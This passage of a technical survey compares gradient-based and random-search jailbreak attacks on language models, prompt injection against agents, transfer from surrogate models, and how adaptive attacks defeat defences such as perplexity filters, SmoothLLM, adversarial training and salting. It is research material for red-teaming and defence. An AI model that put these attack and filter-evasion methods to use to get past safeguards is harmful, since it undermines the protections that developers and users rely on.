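The paper's formula adds up the losses of the ten target tokens, but values of this size look more like averages per token. If so, an average loss of 4.43 means each target token typically had a probability of about 1 percent, and even greedy coordinate gradient was usually far from producing the whole target. A model that gave each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.4 per token. On Llama 2, random search reached a loss only slightly lower than this, and the loss for RAILS was higher.

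Greedy coordinate gradient and projected descent perform about equally well. Projected descent had the lower loss on two models and greedy coordinate gradient on three. Their success rates were also close in the earlier test by Geisler and colleagues.

The Gumbel-softmax attack and PEZ both use gradients but did slightly worse than LLS, the best attack without them. How an attack searches after computing the gradient also matters a great deal. Universal triggers, AutoPrompt and greedy coordinate gradient all rank swaps by the same linear estimate, but greedy coordinate gradient has about half the loss of the other two.

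When the researchers automatically tuned the settings of greedy coordinate gradient on one of the five models, its average loss fell from 4.43 to 3.26. The shortlist by direction that Xu and colleagues proposed reached 3.26 without tuning and beat untuned greedy coordinate gradient on every model. But after the same kind of tuning it averaged 3.46, which removed its advantage, so differences of about one point in this comparison may come from the settings rather than the method.

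*Claudini* warns against using the ranking to measure how dangerous each attack is. An attack that ranks low may depend on features the researchers removed. For example, the expected-reward version of greedy coordinate gradient, without its judge, had a loss of about 16 and ranked near the bottom, although it had beaten the fixed-target version in tests by Geisler and colleagues.

### How much the gradient contributes

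In two tests with more realistic targets, random swaps did about as well as swaps chosen with the gradient, even though, judging from the ranking, an attacker without gradients should do much worse.

Nurlanov and colleagues tested greedy coordinate gradient and a basic version of RAILS, which makes random swaps, on Llama-2-7B. Both attacks used 20 free tokens and 250,000 evaluations of the loss. Greedy coordinate gradient succeeded on 45% (±5 points) of the requests, and the basic version of RAILS succeeded on 42% (±4 points).

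The full version of RAILS reached 80 percent, but this is weak evidence about whether gradients help. RAILS saves the prompts it tries during the search, selects a varied set of them, and uses a judge model to find those that produce harmful replies. Greedy coordinate gradient had no such selection step in the comparison and might have gained just as much from one.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested attacks on AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks such as sending email, in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. The attacker hides an instruction in a message or document that the agent will read, and places free tokens before and after it. An attempt succeeds if the agent carries out the instruction. On Qwen3-4B, about 33 percent of attempts succeeded with random proposals and about 25 percent with gradient-guided ones, when everything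 else was the same.

The test covered two of the study's four simulated workplaces, with at most 40 combinations of task and instruction, so the difference of eight points could easily be due to chance. Hofer and colleagues describe the two rates as comparable. They suggest the loss may be too irregular for a local gradient to help much, and conclude that gradients have limited benefit in attacks on tokens. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results in *Claudini*, where the best attacks with gradients had less than half the loss of any attack without them.

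The budgets were too similar to explain the conflict. Hofer and colleagues tested 256 candidates in each of 800 steps, about 205,000 in total, and Nurlanov and colleagues used 250,000 evaluations. The budget in *Claudini* allows roughly 300,000 forward passes on a 7-billion-parameter model, if each pass processes only the 15 free tokens and the 10 target tokens.

The choice of model does not explain it either, since *Claudini* and the RAILS test both include Llama-2-7B. The use of the true loss also does not explain it, because random search, both versions of RAILS, and the random variant in the agent test all use that loss to choose between candidates.

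The target output is a more likely explanation. A chatbot already assigns some probability to opening its reply with agreement, and the hidden text in the agent test states the instruction in plain words. In one of the two workplaces, that instruction succeeded about 25 percent of the time without any added tokens. Ten random tokens are much harder to produce because the model has no tendency to write them.

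How much the gradient helps could depend on how common useful swaps are. If one random swap in 100 is useful, a batch of 256 random candidates contains at least one useful swap 92 percent of the time, so the gradient can help only a little. If only one swap in 10,000 is useful, the chance falls to 2.5 percent. A shortlist that made useful swaps ten times as common would raise it to 23 percent.

The studies also used different measures. *Claudini* reports the loss, while the other two count successful attacks, and a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean more successes. Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that random swaps are as good as gradients at making the model produce the target opening, but their figures are for harmful replies. None of the three studies compared random and gradient-guided proposals on both kinds of target using both measures, so the explanation remains untested.

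In one version of greedy coordinate gradient, Ciosek and colleagues replaced the exact gradient with a linear prediction based on activations from partway through the model. The success rates on HarmBench hardly changed, at 4.4 percent on Qwen3-4B, 50.9 percent on Qwen2.5-3B and 19.4 percent on Llama-2-7B. The attack also ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast, so computing the gradient must have taken a larger share of the time than it would with 256 candidates per step.

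An approximate gradient was therefore good enough for these models and targets. Either a rough shortlist is sufficient, or the shortlist hardly matters as long as the attack measures the true loss of each candidate. The test with random tokens cannot show which explanation is right, because it left out both the gradient and the loss measurements. Proposing candidates at random and measuring their true losses would have separated the two explanations, but Ciosek and colleagues did not run that test.

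Even if random proposals work just as well for harmful requests, the attacker still has to measure the loss. RAILS doesn't need the model's weights, but it does need the model's scores for the target tokens on hundreds of thousands of prompts.

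## What the attacker must have access to

Projected gradient descent needs access to a model's weights, while RAILS does not. People sometimes say that projected gradient descent "depends on access to model state", which is true if "model state" means the weights but false if it means activations left over from earlier conversations. The phrase could also refer to the context, which the attacker has to know or guess, or to the attack's record of its own progress, which is stored on the attacker's computer and isn't part of the model.

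### One iteration of projected gradient descent

To run Geisler and colleagues' attack on token mixtures, the attacker first downloads the model's weights, its tokenizer and the code that defines its architecture, meaning the order of the layers and the formulas they use. The table shows how the attacker's program uses them in one iteration.

| Step | Reads from the model's files | Computes from the current input | Stores between iterations |
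|---|---|---|---|
| Build the input | tokenizer, embedding table | mixed embeddings | token mixture, surrounding text |
| Forward pass | weights of every layer | activations, loss | target reply |
| Backward pass | weights of every layer | input gradient | nothing |
| Update and project | nothing | nothing | mixture, step size, momentum |
| Round and test | all weights | activations and loss for the real tokens | best prompt so far |

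The program discards the activations after each backward pass, because the next iteration has a different input and therefore different activations.

The attack's own data takes up little memory compared with the model's weights. Geisler and colleagues use the Adam optimizer, which keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. With 20 free positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the mixture has 640,000 entries, so the mixture and the two averages come to 1.92 million numbers. At 32 bits each, these take up about 8 megabytes, while the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

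In the word scorer example, the attacker only has to keep δ from one step to the next. After the second step of projected gradient descent, δ was (1, 0). The slopes there, (−0.6, 0.4), depend only on that point and the scorer's coefficients, so an attacker who saved (1, 0) could take the third step later with the same result. If the attack used momentum, they would have to save that too.

Some attacks save activations, but only to avoid repeating work. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *FlashRT*, study attackers who hide a short piece of text in a long document that a model will read. Each candidate text differs from the last by a few tokens, and the mask stops earlier tokens from taking in later ones, so the keys and values for everything before the hidden text stay the same. The attacker computes all activations on their own copy of the model and can store these keys and values in an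 attention cache for reuse. For the tokens after the hidden text, FlashRT recomputes only some of the activations and accepts an approximate loss. On one collection of long documents, these savings and a gradient that takes less computation reduced the running time from 2,737 to 1,040 seconds and the memory from 164.8 to 53.7 gigabytes.

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has the model's parameters, the target instruction and the context, which matches the table. A service that returned the input gradient for any prompt could replace the weights, but an attack on mixtures or embeddings would also need the service to accept those as input. The table doesn't list the target's activations from earlier sessions, which would be of little use to an attacker because they belong to different inputs. Clearing the context can affect only one of the things the attacker needs, the surrounding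 text.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who can't see the weights can still estimate a slope by changing the input slightly and watching the score. The estimate for coordinate i is

∂L/∂x_i ≈ ( L(x + h·u_i) − L(x) ) / h

where h is a small step and u_i is the vector with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. This is the finite-difference method. In the word scorer, the margin is 0.5 at the origin and 0.494 at (0.01, 0), so the first slope is (0.494 − 0.5)/0.01 = −0.6. At (0, 0.01) the margin is 0.499, which gives a slope of −0.1. Three queries have recovered the whole gradient without any knowledge of the formula.

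If the step is too small, rounding in the scorer's output can distort the estimated slopes. If the scorer reported only two decimal places, the same queries would return 0.50, 0.49 and 0.50, and the estimated slopes would be −1 and 0. A step of 0.1 would give the right slopes even after rounding, because this margin is linear along each axis. A real network's loss curves, so a longer step introduces its own error. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) describes the step size as something attackers have to tune in practice.

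The larger problem is the number of queries, which grows with the number of coordinates.

| Input | Coordinates | Queries for one gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Word scorer | 2 | 3 |
| Soup sentence in Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | 32,769 |
| Photograph in the classifier Inception v3 | 268,203 | 268,204 |
| Mixture of 32,000 tokens at 20 positions | 640,000 | 640,001 |

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient with one forward and one backward pass. Without the weights, the attacker can estimate it from the model's scores. *ZOO* (2017) introduced an attack on image classifiers that does this by measuring the score on both sides of the current point, which takes two queries per coordinate. The paper warned that estimating every coordinate for each update could be impractical for large models. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) notes that ZOO also runs for hundreds to thousands of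 iterations.

Later attacks used fewer queries by accepting a worse estimate of the gradient. *AutoZOOM* (2018) measures the slope along random directions instead of along each coordinate, multiplies each direction by its slope, and averages the results. In the word scorer, the slope is −0.7 along (1, 1) and −0.5 along (1, −1). The average of −0.7 × (1, 1) and −0.5 × (1, −1) is (−0.6, −0.1), which is the exact gradient; two directions are enough here because there are only two coordinates. With far fewer directions than coordinates, the average is only a rough estimate, but that may be enough. Ilyas and colleagues gave a fifth of the coordinates of an image's gradient the right sign and chose the other signs at random, so about 60 percent were right. A single sign step then made the classifier mislabel more than 60 percent of the images.

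Ilyas and colleagues also found that the gradients at successive steps of an attack point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.9. Their attack therefore stores its last estimate on the attacker's computer and corrects it. The previous best method failed on 22.2 percent of images within 10,000 queries. Reusing the last estimate reduced failures to 11.6 percent. Also assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients reduced them to 4.6 percent, with an average of 1,117 queries per success. An attacker on a language model could reuse estimates but could not apply the pixel assumption, because neighbouring coordinates of an embedding have no such relation.

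These attacks all submit inputs that differ from one another by tiny amounts. An interface that accepts only text doesn't allow this, because no word has the embedding (0.01, 0). The smallest possible change is to replace one token with another, and measuring the effect of that single swap doesn't give a slope.

An attacker who sees only the text reply also can't see the score. The word scorer outputs "negative" for the original word and for A, C and D, so this attacker would measure a difference of zero between any two of them. *Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA* (2024) avoids this problem by using a function to grade how well each reply serves the harmful request, then searching for text with a high average grade. Such a search can succeed, but it does not follow the model's gradient.

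### Preparing the attack on another model

An attacker can use the exact gradient of a surrogate, a model whose weights they have, instead of estimating the hidden model's gradient, and hope that the finished prompt transfers to the target. The prompt has to be text because each language model has its own embeddings. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found a similar limit in image classifiers. Changes to the raw image could fool other classifiers, but changes to one classifier's internal representations, at any of four layers, showed little or no transfer. All the classifiers accept the same images, but each has its own internal representations.

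The first results for chatbots came in 2023, when *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* reported that prompts prepared on two versions of Vicuna succeeded 87.9 percent of the time on GPT-3.5, 66 percent on PaLM-2, 53.6 percent on GPT-4 and 2.1 percent on Claude 2.

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) disputed that such transfer is reliable. It found that adversarial prompts did not transfer to models trained on human preferences between replies, such as Llama 2 and Gemma, and it saw little transfer to GPT-4. Prompts optimized on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion version, and vice versa. Of three prompts optimized on both versions at once, two produced no harmful replies from either. The paper acknowledges that these failures don't rule out a transferable prompt, but they show that an attacker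 who runs greedy coordinate gradient can't rely on finding one.

More recent results are mixed. Xu and colleagues optimized one suffix on Vicuna-7B, using 25 requests and 500 steps. Its success rate was 82 percent on GPT-3.5 Turbo but low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) also describe poor transfer as a weakness of these attacks, and instead train a program to generate many new suffixes from successful ones. The commercial models in both studies are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current chatbots.

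Broader figures exist for open models. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) prepared prompts on 20 models, with 100 harmful requests each, and tested them on other models. The prompts succeeded 36 percent of the time on Mistral-7B. The rate on Mistral-7B was 11.8 percent when the requests came from HarmBench and the prompts were prepared on only five models.

#### Which models make good surrogates

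*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) concludes that a prompt is more likely to transfer from a surrogate to a target if the two models represent text in similar ways. Wertheizer and colleagues found this only within families of related models. They measured similarity by checking whether two models place the same prompts close together. The rank correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.91 within a family but −0.34 between families, where more similar pairs had slightly less transfer. Three other measures of similarity gave the same reversal.

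Similarity between models can't fully explain transfer, because similarity is symmetric and attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found that suffixes prepared on a small Llama 3.2 worked better on a small Qwen 2.5 than the other way round. They describe the Llama model as more strongly aligned. When models come from different families, differences in how firmly each target refuses may therefore matter more than similarity, though neither study tested this.

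Ball and colleagues looked inside the models for a better predictor. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and calculated a "refusal direction" v, which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. If a is the activation for a request and a′ the activation after adding the suffix, the suffix's push is

push = a · v − a′ · v

The suffixes that transferred to other requests were mostly those that pushed strongly away from refusal. Requests that pointed less strongly along v before the suffix was added were also easier to attack. Similarity in meaning between requests mattered much less.

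A surrogate may work best when the hidden model descends from it. Companies often take a public model, train it further and keep the new weights private. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained a predictor on the public model's activations to tell which adversarial prompts would also work on a descendant. For descendants of Llama-2-7B-chat left out of its training, the predictor's accuracy was about 75 percent or higher when it used activations from the 15th layer onwards.

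*Snare* (2026) found almost no transfer in either direction between a base model and a version of it with a small set of added weights, but those weights were trained to defend against suffix attacks. The two results are compatible if ordinary further training leaves the public model's weaknesses in place, while training aimed at the attack can remove or shift them.

An attacker can also make a surrogate more like the target. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* improved transfer by training the surrogate on the target's replies to harmless requests, which any user can collect. According to the same paper, weak judges tend to overestimate transfer significantly, so some of the high transfer rates in this literature may be inflated.

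A low transfer rate doesn't protect a model whose weights are public. Wertheizer and colleagues trained five models to represent harmful prompts differently from other models, after which transferred prompts succeeded at most 1.1 percent of the time. But projected gradient descent on embeddings, using the defended models' weights, still succeeded on 40 to 88 percent of requests against the two largest models.

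### Predicting the gradient from activations

Ciosek and colleagues' predicted gradients might look like another way to manage without the weights, since the attack no longer runs a backward pass. The predictor is a linear formula

∇_x S ≈ A h + b

where S is the model's score for the target output and h is the vector of activations at a chosen layer. The program runs the model only as far as that layer, multiplies by A and adds b.

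On Qwen3-4B, this raised the speed of the single sign step on embeddings from 5.1 to 60.5 prompts per second. The success rate fell by almost half, but the number of successes per second rose from 0.65 to 4.11. The advantage is much smaller for attacks with many steps. The table compares success rates, in percent, on the HarmBench requests.

| Model | One step, exact | One step, predicted | Ten steps, exact | Ten steps, predicted |
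|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 6.8 | 35.6 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 | 11.6 | 72.1 | 18.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6 | 15.4 | 49.3 | 15.4 |

Unlike exact gradients, predicted gradients benefited from the extra steps on only one of the three models. Ciosek and colleagues suspect prediction errors accumulate from step to step. Greedy coordinate gradient was hardly affected, probably because it checks the true loss of each candidate.

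The method saves time, but the attacker needs as much access as before. To find A and b, the program runs full forward and backward passes on a set of training prompts, records the activations and the exact gradients, and fits the formula to them. Anyone who can do that could have run the exact attack. During the attack, the program still has to read activations from the middle of the model and feed it shifted embeddings, and an ordinary chatbot allows neither. (These activations come from the prompt under attack, not from earlier sessions.)

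Training the predictor also took between 159 and 260 seconds in one setting with Qwen2.5-3B, and the method was faster overall only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacked prompts. Each predictor is specific to a model, layer, objective and type of prompt, so an attacker may have to retrain it if any of these changes. On JailbreakBench, predicted gradients reduced the success rate of the single sign step on Qwen2.5-3B from 22 to 4 percent.

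### Guessing a hidden system prompt

An attacker who has the right weights may still not know the full prompt. Companies usually place a system prompt, or standing instructions, before the user's text, and *AdvPrompter* (2024) notes that users of closed models typically can't remove it. The attack by Geisler and colleagues can include a system prompt in the fixed text before the free tokens. If the attacker guesses the system prompt wrong, the attack uses gradients computed on a different input from the one the target will receive.

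The word scorer can show the effect. In a real model, the slopes at one word depend on the text around it as well as on the weights. Suppose that a hidden system prompt changes the margin to

m′(δ) = 0.5 − 0.6δ1 − 0.3δ2

while the weights stay the same.

| Word | Margin without the system prompt | Margin with it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | −0.28 |
| B | −0.25 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.14 | 0.14 |

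An attacker who prepared the attack without the system prompt would choose B, which now fails, while A would have worked. An attacker who suspects there is a system prompt but isn't sure can prepare both words and submit each in turn.

They can also look for one input that works in every context they consider likely. If c_1, …, c_N are possible contexts, the attacker minimizes the average loss

(1/N) Σ_i L(δ; c_i)

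much as the search for universal triggers does with a batch of inputs. *LARGO* (2025) uses an average of this form over batches of ten harmful requests, all followed by the same adversarial embedding. It varies the user's request, but the formula would be the same for varying the system prompt.

The choice of loss affects which point scores better on average across the two contexts. Within the square with ε = 1, projected gradient descent without the system prompt ended at (1, −1), where the margin is −0.5. With the system prompt, the margin there is 0.2, so the attack fails. At (1, 0) the margin is −0.1 in both contexts, so the attack succeeds in both. Yet the average margin is lower at (1, −1), at −0.15, because the large success in one context outweighs the failure in the other. The average cross-entropy of "positive" is also slightly lower at (1, −1), at 0.636 against 0.644. Carlini and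 Wagner's clipped margin avoids this problem because it stays at zero once the margin falls below zero. Its average is 0.1 at (1, −1) and zero at (1, 0).

It is less clear how much a wrong guess about the system prompt lowers the success rate on real models. The closest evidence comes from changing the request instead. On Mistral-7B, Wertheizer and colleagues took suffixes optimized for one harmful request and added them unchanged to unrelated ones, and 51.3 percent of the attempts succeeded. The rate hardly depended on the topics of the two requests. Ball and colleagues found suffixes that failed on the request they were optimized for but worked on others, though reuse succeeded much less often on Llama 3.2 than on Qwen 2.5. A new system prompt, like a new request, changes the text before the free tokens, but it may be harder to overcome because a company can write it specifically to make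 the model refuse.

Some steps of the attack require less accurate knowledge of the context than others. FlashRT saves memory by computing its gradient from only part of the document around the hidden text, and the search still works. Wang and colleagues found that errors in the loss do more damage, because they can lead the search to accept the wrong candidate. An attacker who knows the context only roughly may therefore get a useful shortlist of replacement tokens but choose poorly from it.

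## How a claimed defence is tested

An attack on the word scorer succeeds when the attacker finds word B, and a defender can stop the attack in several ways. Retraining could change the coefficients so that B no longer changes the answer. Hiding the slopes would make B harder to find but leave it just as effective. A filter could reject B before it reaches the scorer. Any of these can reduce the attack's success rate to zero, so the success rate alone doesn't show what the defence achieved.

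The difference matters once the attacker changes method. Hiding the slopes does not stop an attacker who tries all four words, whereas the retrained scorer would still answer correctly. A filter works until the attacker finds an effective word that it accepts. Stateful detection, which records past queries, is this kind of filter. Clearing the context is meant to make the attack harder to compute.

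### Hidden gradients

Defensive distillation was an early case of *gradient masking*, which leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the team defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially. They describe three causes of gradient masking and a general way for an attacker to overcome each.

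A *shattered* gradient is missing or wrong, often because the defence includes an operation with no useful derivative. Suppose the defender of the word scorer rounds both numbers of the shift to the nearest multiple of 0.5. A tiny change to δ then has no effect, so the slopes are zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent never leaves the original word. To get around this, the attacker can run the defence unchanged on the forward pass and use a smooth approximation of it on the backward pass. Rounding moves a number only slightly, so the attacker can ignore it on the backward pass and use the scorer's slopes at the rounded point. With steps of 0.2, the shift goes to (0.2, 0.2), (0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.8, 0). The last point rounds to (1, 0), where the margin is −0.1, and the attack succeeds. PEZ handles rounding to real tokens the same way.

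A *stochastic* gradient changes from run to run because the defence is random. Suppose the defender adds or subtracts 0.5 at random from each number of the shift. At the original word, the slope of the margin for δ2 is then 0.15 half of the time and −0.35 the other half, so an attacker who measures it once often moves in the wrong direction. The average is −0.1, the slope without any noise. If t is a random change to the input,

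∇ E[L(t(x))] = E[∇ L(t(x))]

so the attacker can estimate the slope of the average loss by averaging the slopes from several runs. Ten runs give the right sign about 83 percent of the time in this example, and ten were enough to defeat one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues examined.

Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence passes the input through a network many times in a row. If each of 20 passes multiplies the gradient by 0.1, the final gradient is 10^−20 of its original size. The attacker can avoid this by writing the input as x = h(z), where h produces only inputs that the repeated passes would leave unchanged. The attacker can then optimize z and differentiate through h instead of the long chain.

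Several signs suggest that a defence masks gradients. A single-step attack may succeed more often than an iterative one, or a gradient-free attack more often than a gradient-based one. Random sampling may find adversarial inputs that the gradient-based attack missed. The attack's success rate may stop rising as the perturbation limit ε grows, or stay below 100 percent even when the attacker can change the input without limit.

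These signs are less reliable for text. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that even attacks with no limit on the perturbation often fail on undefended language models unless a person works hard on them. Comparisons with gradient-free attacks are also less reliable, because random token swaps did about as well as greedy coordinate gradient on an ordinary Llama-2-7B. A tester who has the weights can partly avoid these problems by attacking the embeddings without limiting the perturbation. That attack succeeded almost every time on the undefended models in *Soft Prompt Threats*, so its failure on a defended model would be a reason to suspect that the gradients are misleading.

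### Attacks designed for the defence

A defender who claims robustness must show that no attack within the stated limits works, so a single successful attack refutes the claim. For this reason, Athalye and colleagues require an *adaptive attack*, which the tester designs after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. If the defender then changes the defence, the tester must design a new attack.

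A tester who uses several attacks should count an input as broken if any of them succeeds. If one attack works on half of the inputs and another works on the other half, reporting either attack alone gives a success rate of 50 percent, although an attacker who tried both would succeed on every input.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied adaptive attacks to 12 published defences for language models. The defences added instructions to the prompt, trained the model on known attacks, used a separate detector, or relied on information the attacker was not supposed to have. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, often from tests that used a fixed list of old attack prompts or a standard attack with little computing power. The adaptive attacks had a success rate above 90 percent against most of the defences and 71 percent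 against the most resistant one. The team checked the successes by hand.

Gradients played only a small part in this. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly through automated search, reinforcement learning or human effort. In one subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A defence that completely stops projected gradient descent could therefore still give little protection.

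Test results for circuit breakers, one such defence, depended heavily on the attack. Geisler and colleagues' expected-reward attack succeeded on only 23 percent of HarmBench requests, but Nasr and colleagues later reached 100 percent.

Nasr and colleagues don't rank the 12 defences, because the tests used different benchmarks, and they don't measure the resources an attack needs. They assume that the attacker has ample computing power, and argue that a defence isn't truly secure if a cluster of processors can defeat it within a day. This is a reasonable standard for a claim of robustness. But a company may still want a defence that stops only casual attackers, which is why the team accepts that detectors have some practical value.

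### Training on perturbed embeddings

Adversarial training aims to make the model answer correctly on perturbed inputs. Mądry and colleagues' version chooses the weights by solving

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

with δ inside the permitted set. Projected gradient descent approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training then lowers the loss at the perturbed input. This was one of only two defences among the nine whose claims Athalye and colleagues could not reduce. The classifier still labelled 47 percent of small colour photographs correctly under attack.

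Searching for adversarial tokens at every training step would take too long for a chatbot, so recent methods perturb the embeddings instead. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, used examples that each contain a harmful request x, a desired reply y and a harmful reply ŷ. An attack shifts the request's embeddings to make ŷ more likely, and in one version training then lowers

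L = log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y | x + δ)

This is how much the model favours the harmful reply over the desired one, so lowering it raises the desired reply's margin. A separate term rewards helpful answers to ordinary requests, because otherwise the model might learn to refuse everything.

Earlier methods average this loss over the examples. Zhang and colleagues give the harder examples more weight by minimizing

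τ log( (1/n) Σ_i exp(L_i / τ) )

plus a term that helps to set τ during training. If three examples have losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 2.0, the third gets 75 percent of the weight when τ is 1, but only 37 percent when τ is 10. The table shows their results on Zephyr-7B in percent. The average covers plain harmful requests, jailbreak prompts written by people, greedy coordinate gradient, and another automated attack called AutoDAN.

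| Training | Success of greedy coordinate gradient | Average success of four attacks | Score on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 77.5 | 85.6 | 100 |
| Equal weights, released model | 15 | 5 | 97.5 |
| Equal weights, retrained | 22.5 | 7.5 | 90 |
| More weight on hard examples | 12.5 | 3.9 | 100 |

Adversarial training clearly helped against these attacks. The benefit of the new weighting is much less certain, because the test had only 40 harmful requests, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. Against greedy coordinate gradient, the new method did better than the released model by one request, while the two models trained by the same method with equal weights differed from each other by three requests. The improvement was larger on Mistral-7B with a related training method, where average attack success fell from 44.1 to 20.6 percent.

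On Llama-3-8B, one version of the new method reduced the success rate of all four attacks to zero, but the model's score on harmless requests fell to 65 percent. Another version kept the model's usefulness close to that of the earlier method, with an average attack success rate of 4.5 percent. An attack that fails on all 40 requests could still have a true success rate of up to about 9 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). All four were standard text attacks, so the results don't show how well the models would resist an embedding attack or one designed for this training method.

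Training on shifted embeddings protects against attacks that use real words, even though small shifts don't reach the embeddings of other words. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains why. For a simplified model, it proves an upper bound on the error under attacks on the input itself, and that bound falls as the training perturbations grow. This fits the geometry, because a larger set of permitted shifts can include the embeddings of other words. But the model is much simpler than a chatbot, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

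Developers also train models on attacks written in text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's work on emails and documents that contain hidden instructions for an AI agent. In the company's own tests, training on such attacks made Gemini harder to manipulate without a noticeable loss on other tasks. The team still considers the method not enough on its own, since no training set can cover every attack. They also warn that a model may resist hidden instructions only because it is bad at following instructions in general, and that more capable models are sometimes easier to attack.

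### Filters for improbable text

Greedy coordinate gradient often produces strings that look like gibberish, and a filter can look for them with a second language model. The usual measure is perplexity:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the second model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 20 equally likely tokens. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) explains that adversarial suffixes have a much higher perplexity than ordinary prompts, so the filter can reject any prompt above a threshold.

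A filter that measures the perplexity of a whole prompt can miss a short adversarial suffix if the prompt is long. If 200 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and 20 adversarial tokens have a perplexity of 10,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 35. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) therefore tests a filter that calculates the perplexity of every short stretch of the prompt and uses the highest value. A stretch that covers only the suffix would score about 10,000.

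In *GhostPrompt* (2026), a paper on attacking models that accept both images and text, a perplexity filter flagged almost all the prompts with gibberish adversarial suffixes. It also flagged so many ordinary prompts that the paper calls the rate unacceptable. Modifying the attack to lower the measured perplexity restored some of its success.

The larger weakness is that adversarial text can be fluent. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) found suffixes with a median perplexity of 23, at least a thousand times lower than suffixes from greedy coordinate gradient. It concludes that a filter tuned to catch gibberish isn't enough, although measuring the suffix separately from the rest of the prompt might help.

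*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested the perplexity filter on adversarial passages planted among documents that a model searches for answers. It measured the probability that a random adversarial passage has a higher perplexity than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The result was 0.548 on one collection of documents, 0.760 on a second, and 0.197 on a collection of financial texts. The adversarial passages in the financial collection were more fluent than the clean ones, with an average perplexity of 11.4 against 20.1, so rejecting improbable text there would tend to remove clean passages and keep adversarial ones.

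### Random changes to the input

An adversarial prompt may stop working if a few of its tokens change. A defence called SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of the prompt, runs the model on each, and combines the results. Suppose an attack needs all 20 of its tokens, and the defence has a 10 percent chance of changing each one. The attack works in only 12 percent of the copies, and the chance that it works in most of ten copies is about 0.04 percent.

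That calculation assumes an attacker who ignores the defence. An adaptive attacker can optimize the average loss over many random changes to find a prompt that works despite them. If the prompt works on 80 percent of the copies, it will work on a majority of ten copies about 97 percent of the time. Averaging over random changes may take a lot of computation, but that is weak protection. One research team called a broad attack of this kind on its randomized image defence computationally impossible, and measured 32.8 percent accuracy under its own strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the random changes and reduced the accuracy to zero.

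Recent evidence for text is also discouraging. *GhostPrompt* tested a defence that changes how the prompt is split into tokens, which should disrupt a suffix that depends on exact token boundaries. The defence reduced the attack's success by less than 10 percent. Random edits can damage ordinary prompts too, so a defender can't just add more of these edits to protect the model.

### Changing the weights

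A prompt that an attacker prepared on a public model may fail on a model with different weights. In *Locking it down*, Vörös describes how the security company Sophos uses this in a method called salting, named after the practice of adding a random value to each password so that attackers cannot reuse precomputed tables. On harmful prompts, the training penalizes activations that point along the model's original refusal direction, while a second loss term trains the model to keep refusing. Suffixes that worked by pushing activations away from the old direction may then have no effect or even push them towards refusal.

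Sophos collected 300 adversarial prompts for each of two models, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, all of which worked on the original weights. After salting, 2.75 percent still worked on Llama-2-7B and 1.35 percent on Vicuna-7B. These figures may be averages over several runs, since 2.75 percent of 300 isn't a whole number. The training and test requests both came from AdvBench, so some of the improvement could have come from training on similar requests. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same data still left roughly 40 to 60 percent of the attacks working on Llama-2-7B, which suggests that most of the improvement came from salting's change of direction.

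Sophos' *Getting salty with LLMs* (2025), which announced a conference talk on the method, reports the vendor's own results. The published tests only reuse attack prompts from the original models. They show that salting stops this reuse, but without a new attack on the salted weights, they don't show that the new model is harder to attack. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed, but it doesn't measure whether the model refuses harmless requests.

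Wertheizer and colleagues, whose defence stopped nearly all transferred prompts, also attacked the changed weights directly. They ran five kinds of attack on each of five defended models, and the success rate fell in 21 of the 25 combinations and rose in none. Besides the embedding attack, an attack that rewords the request held up well on Llama-3-8B, where its success rate fell only from 50 to 42 percent.

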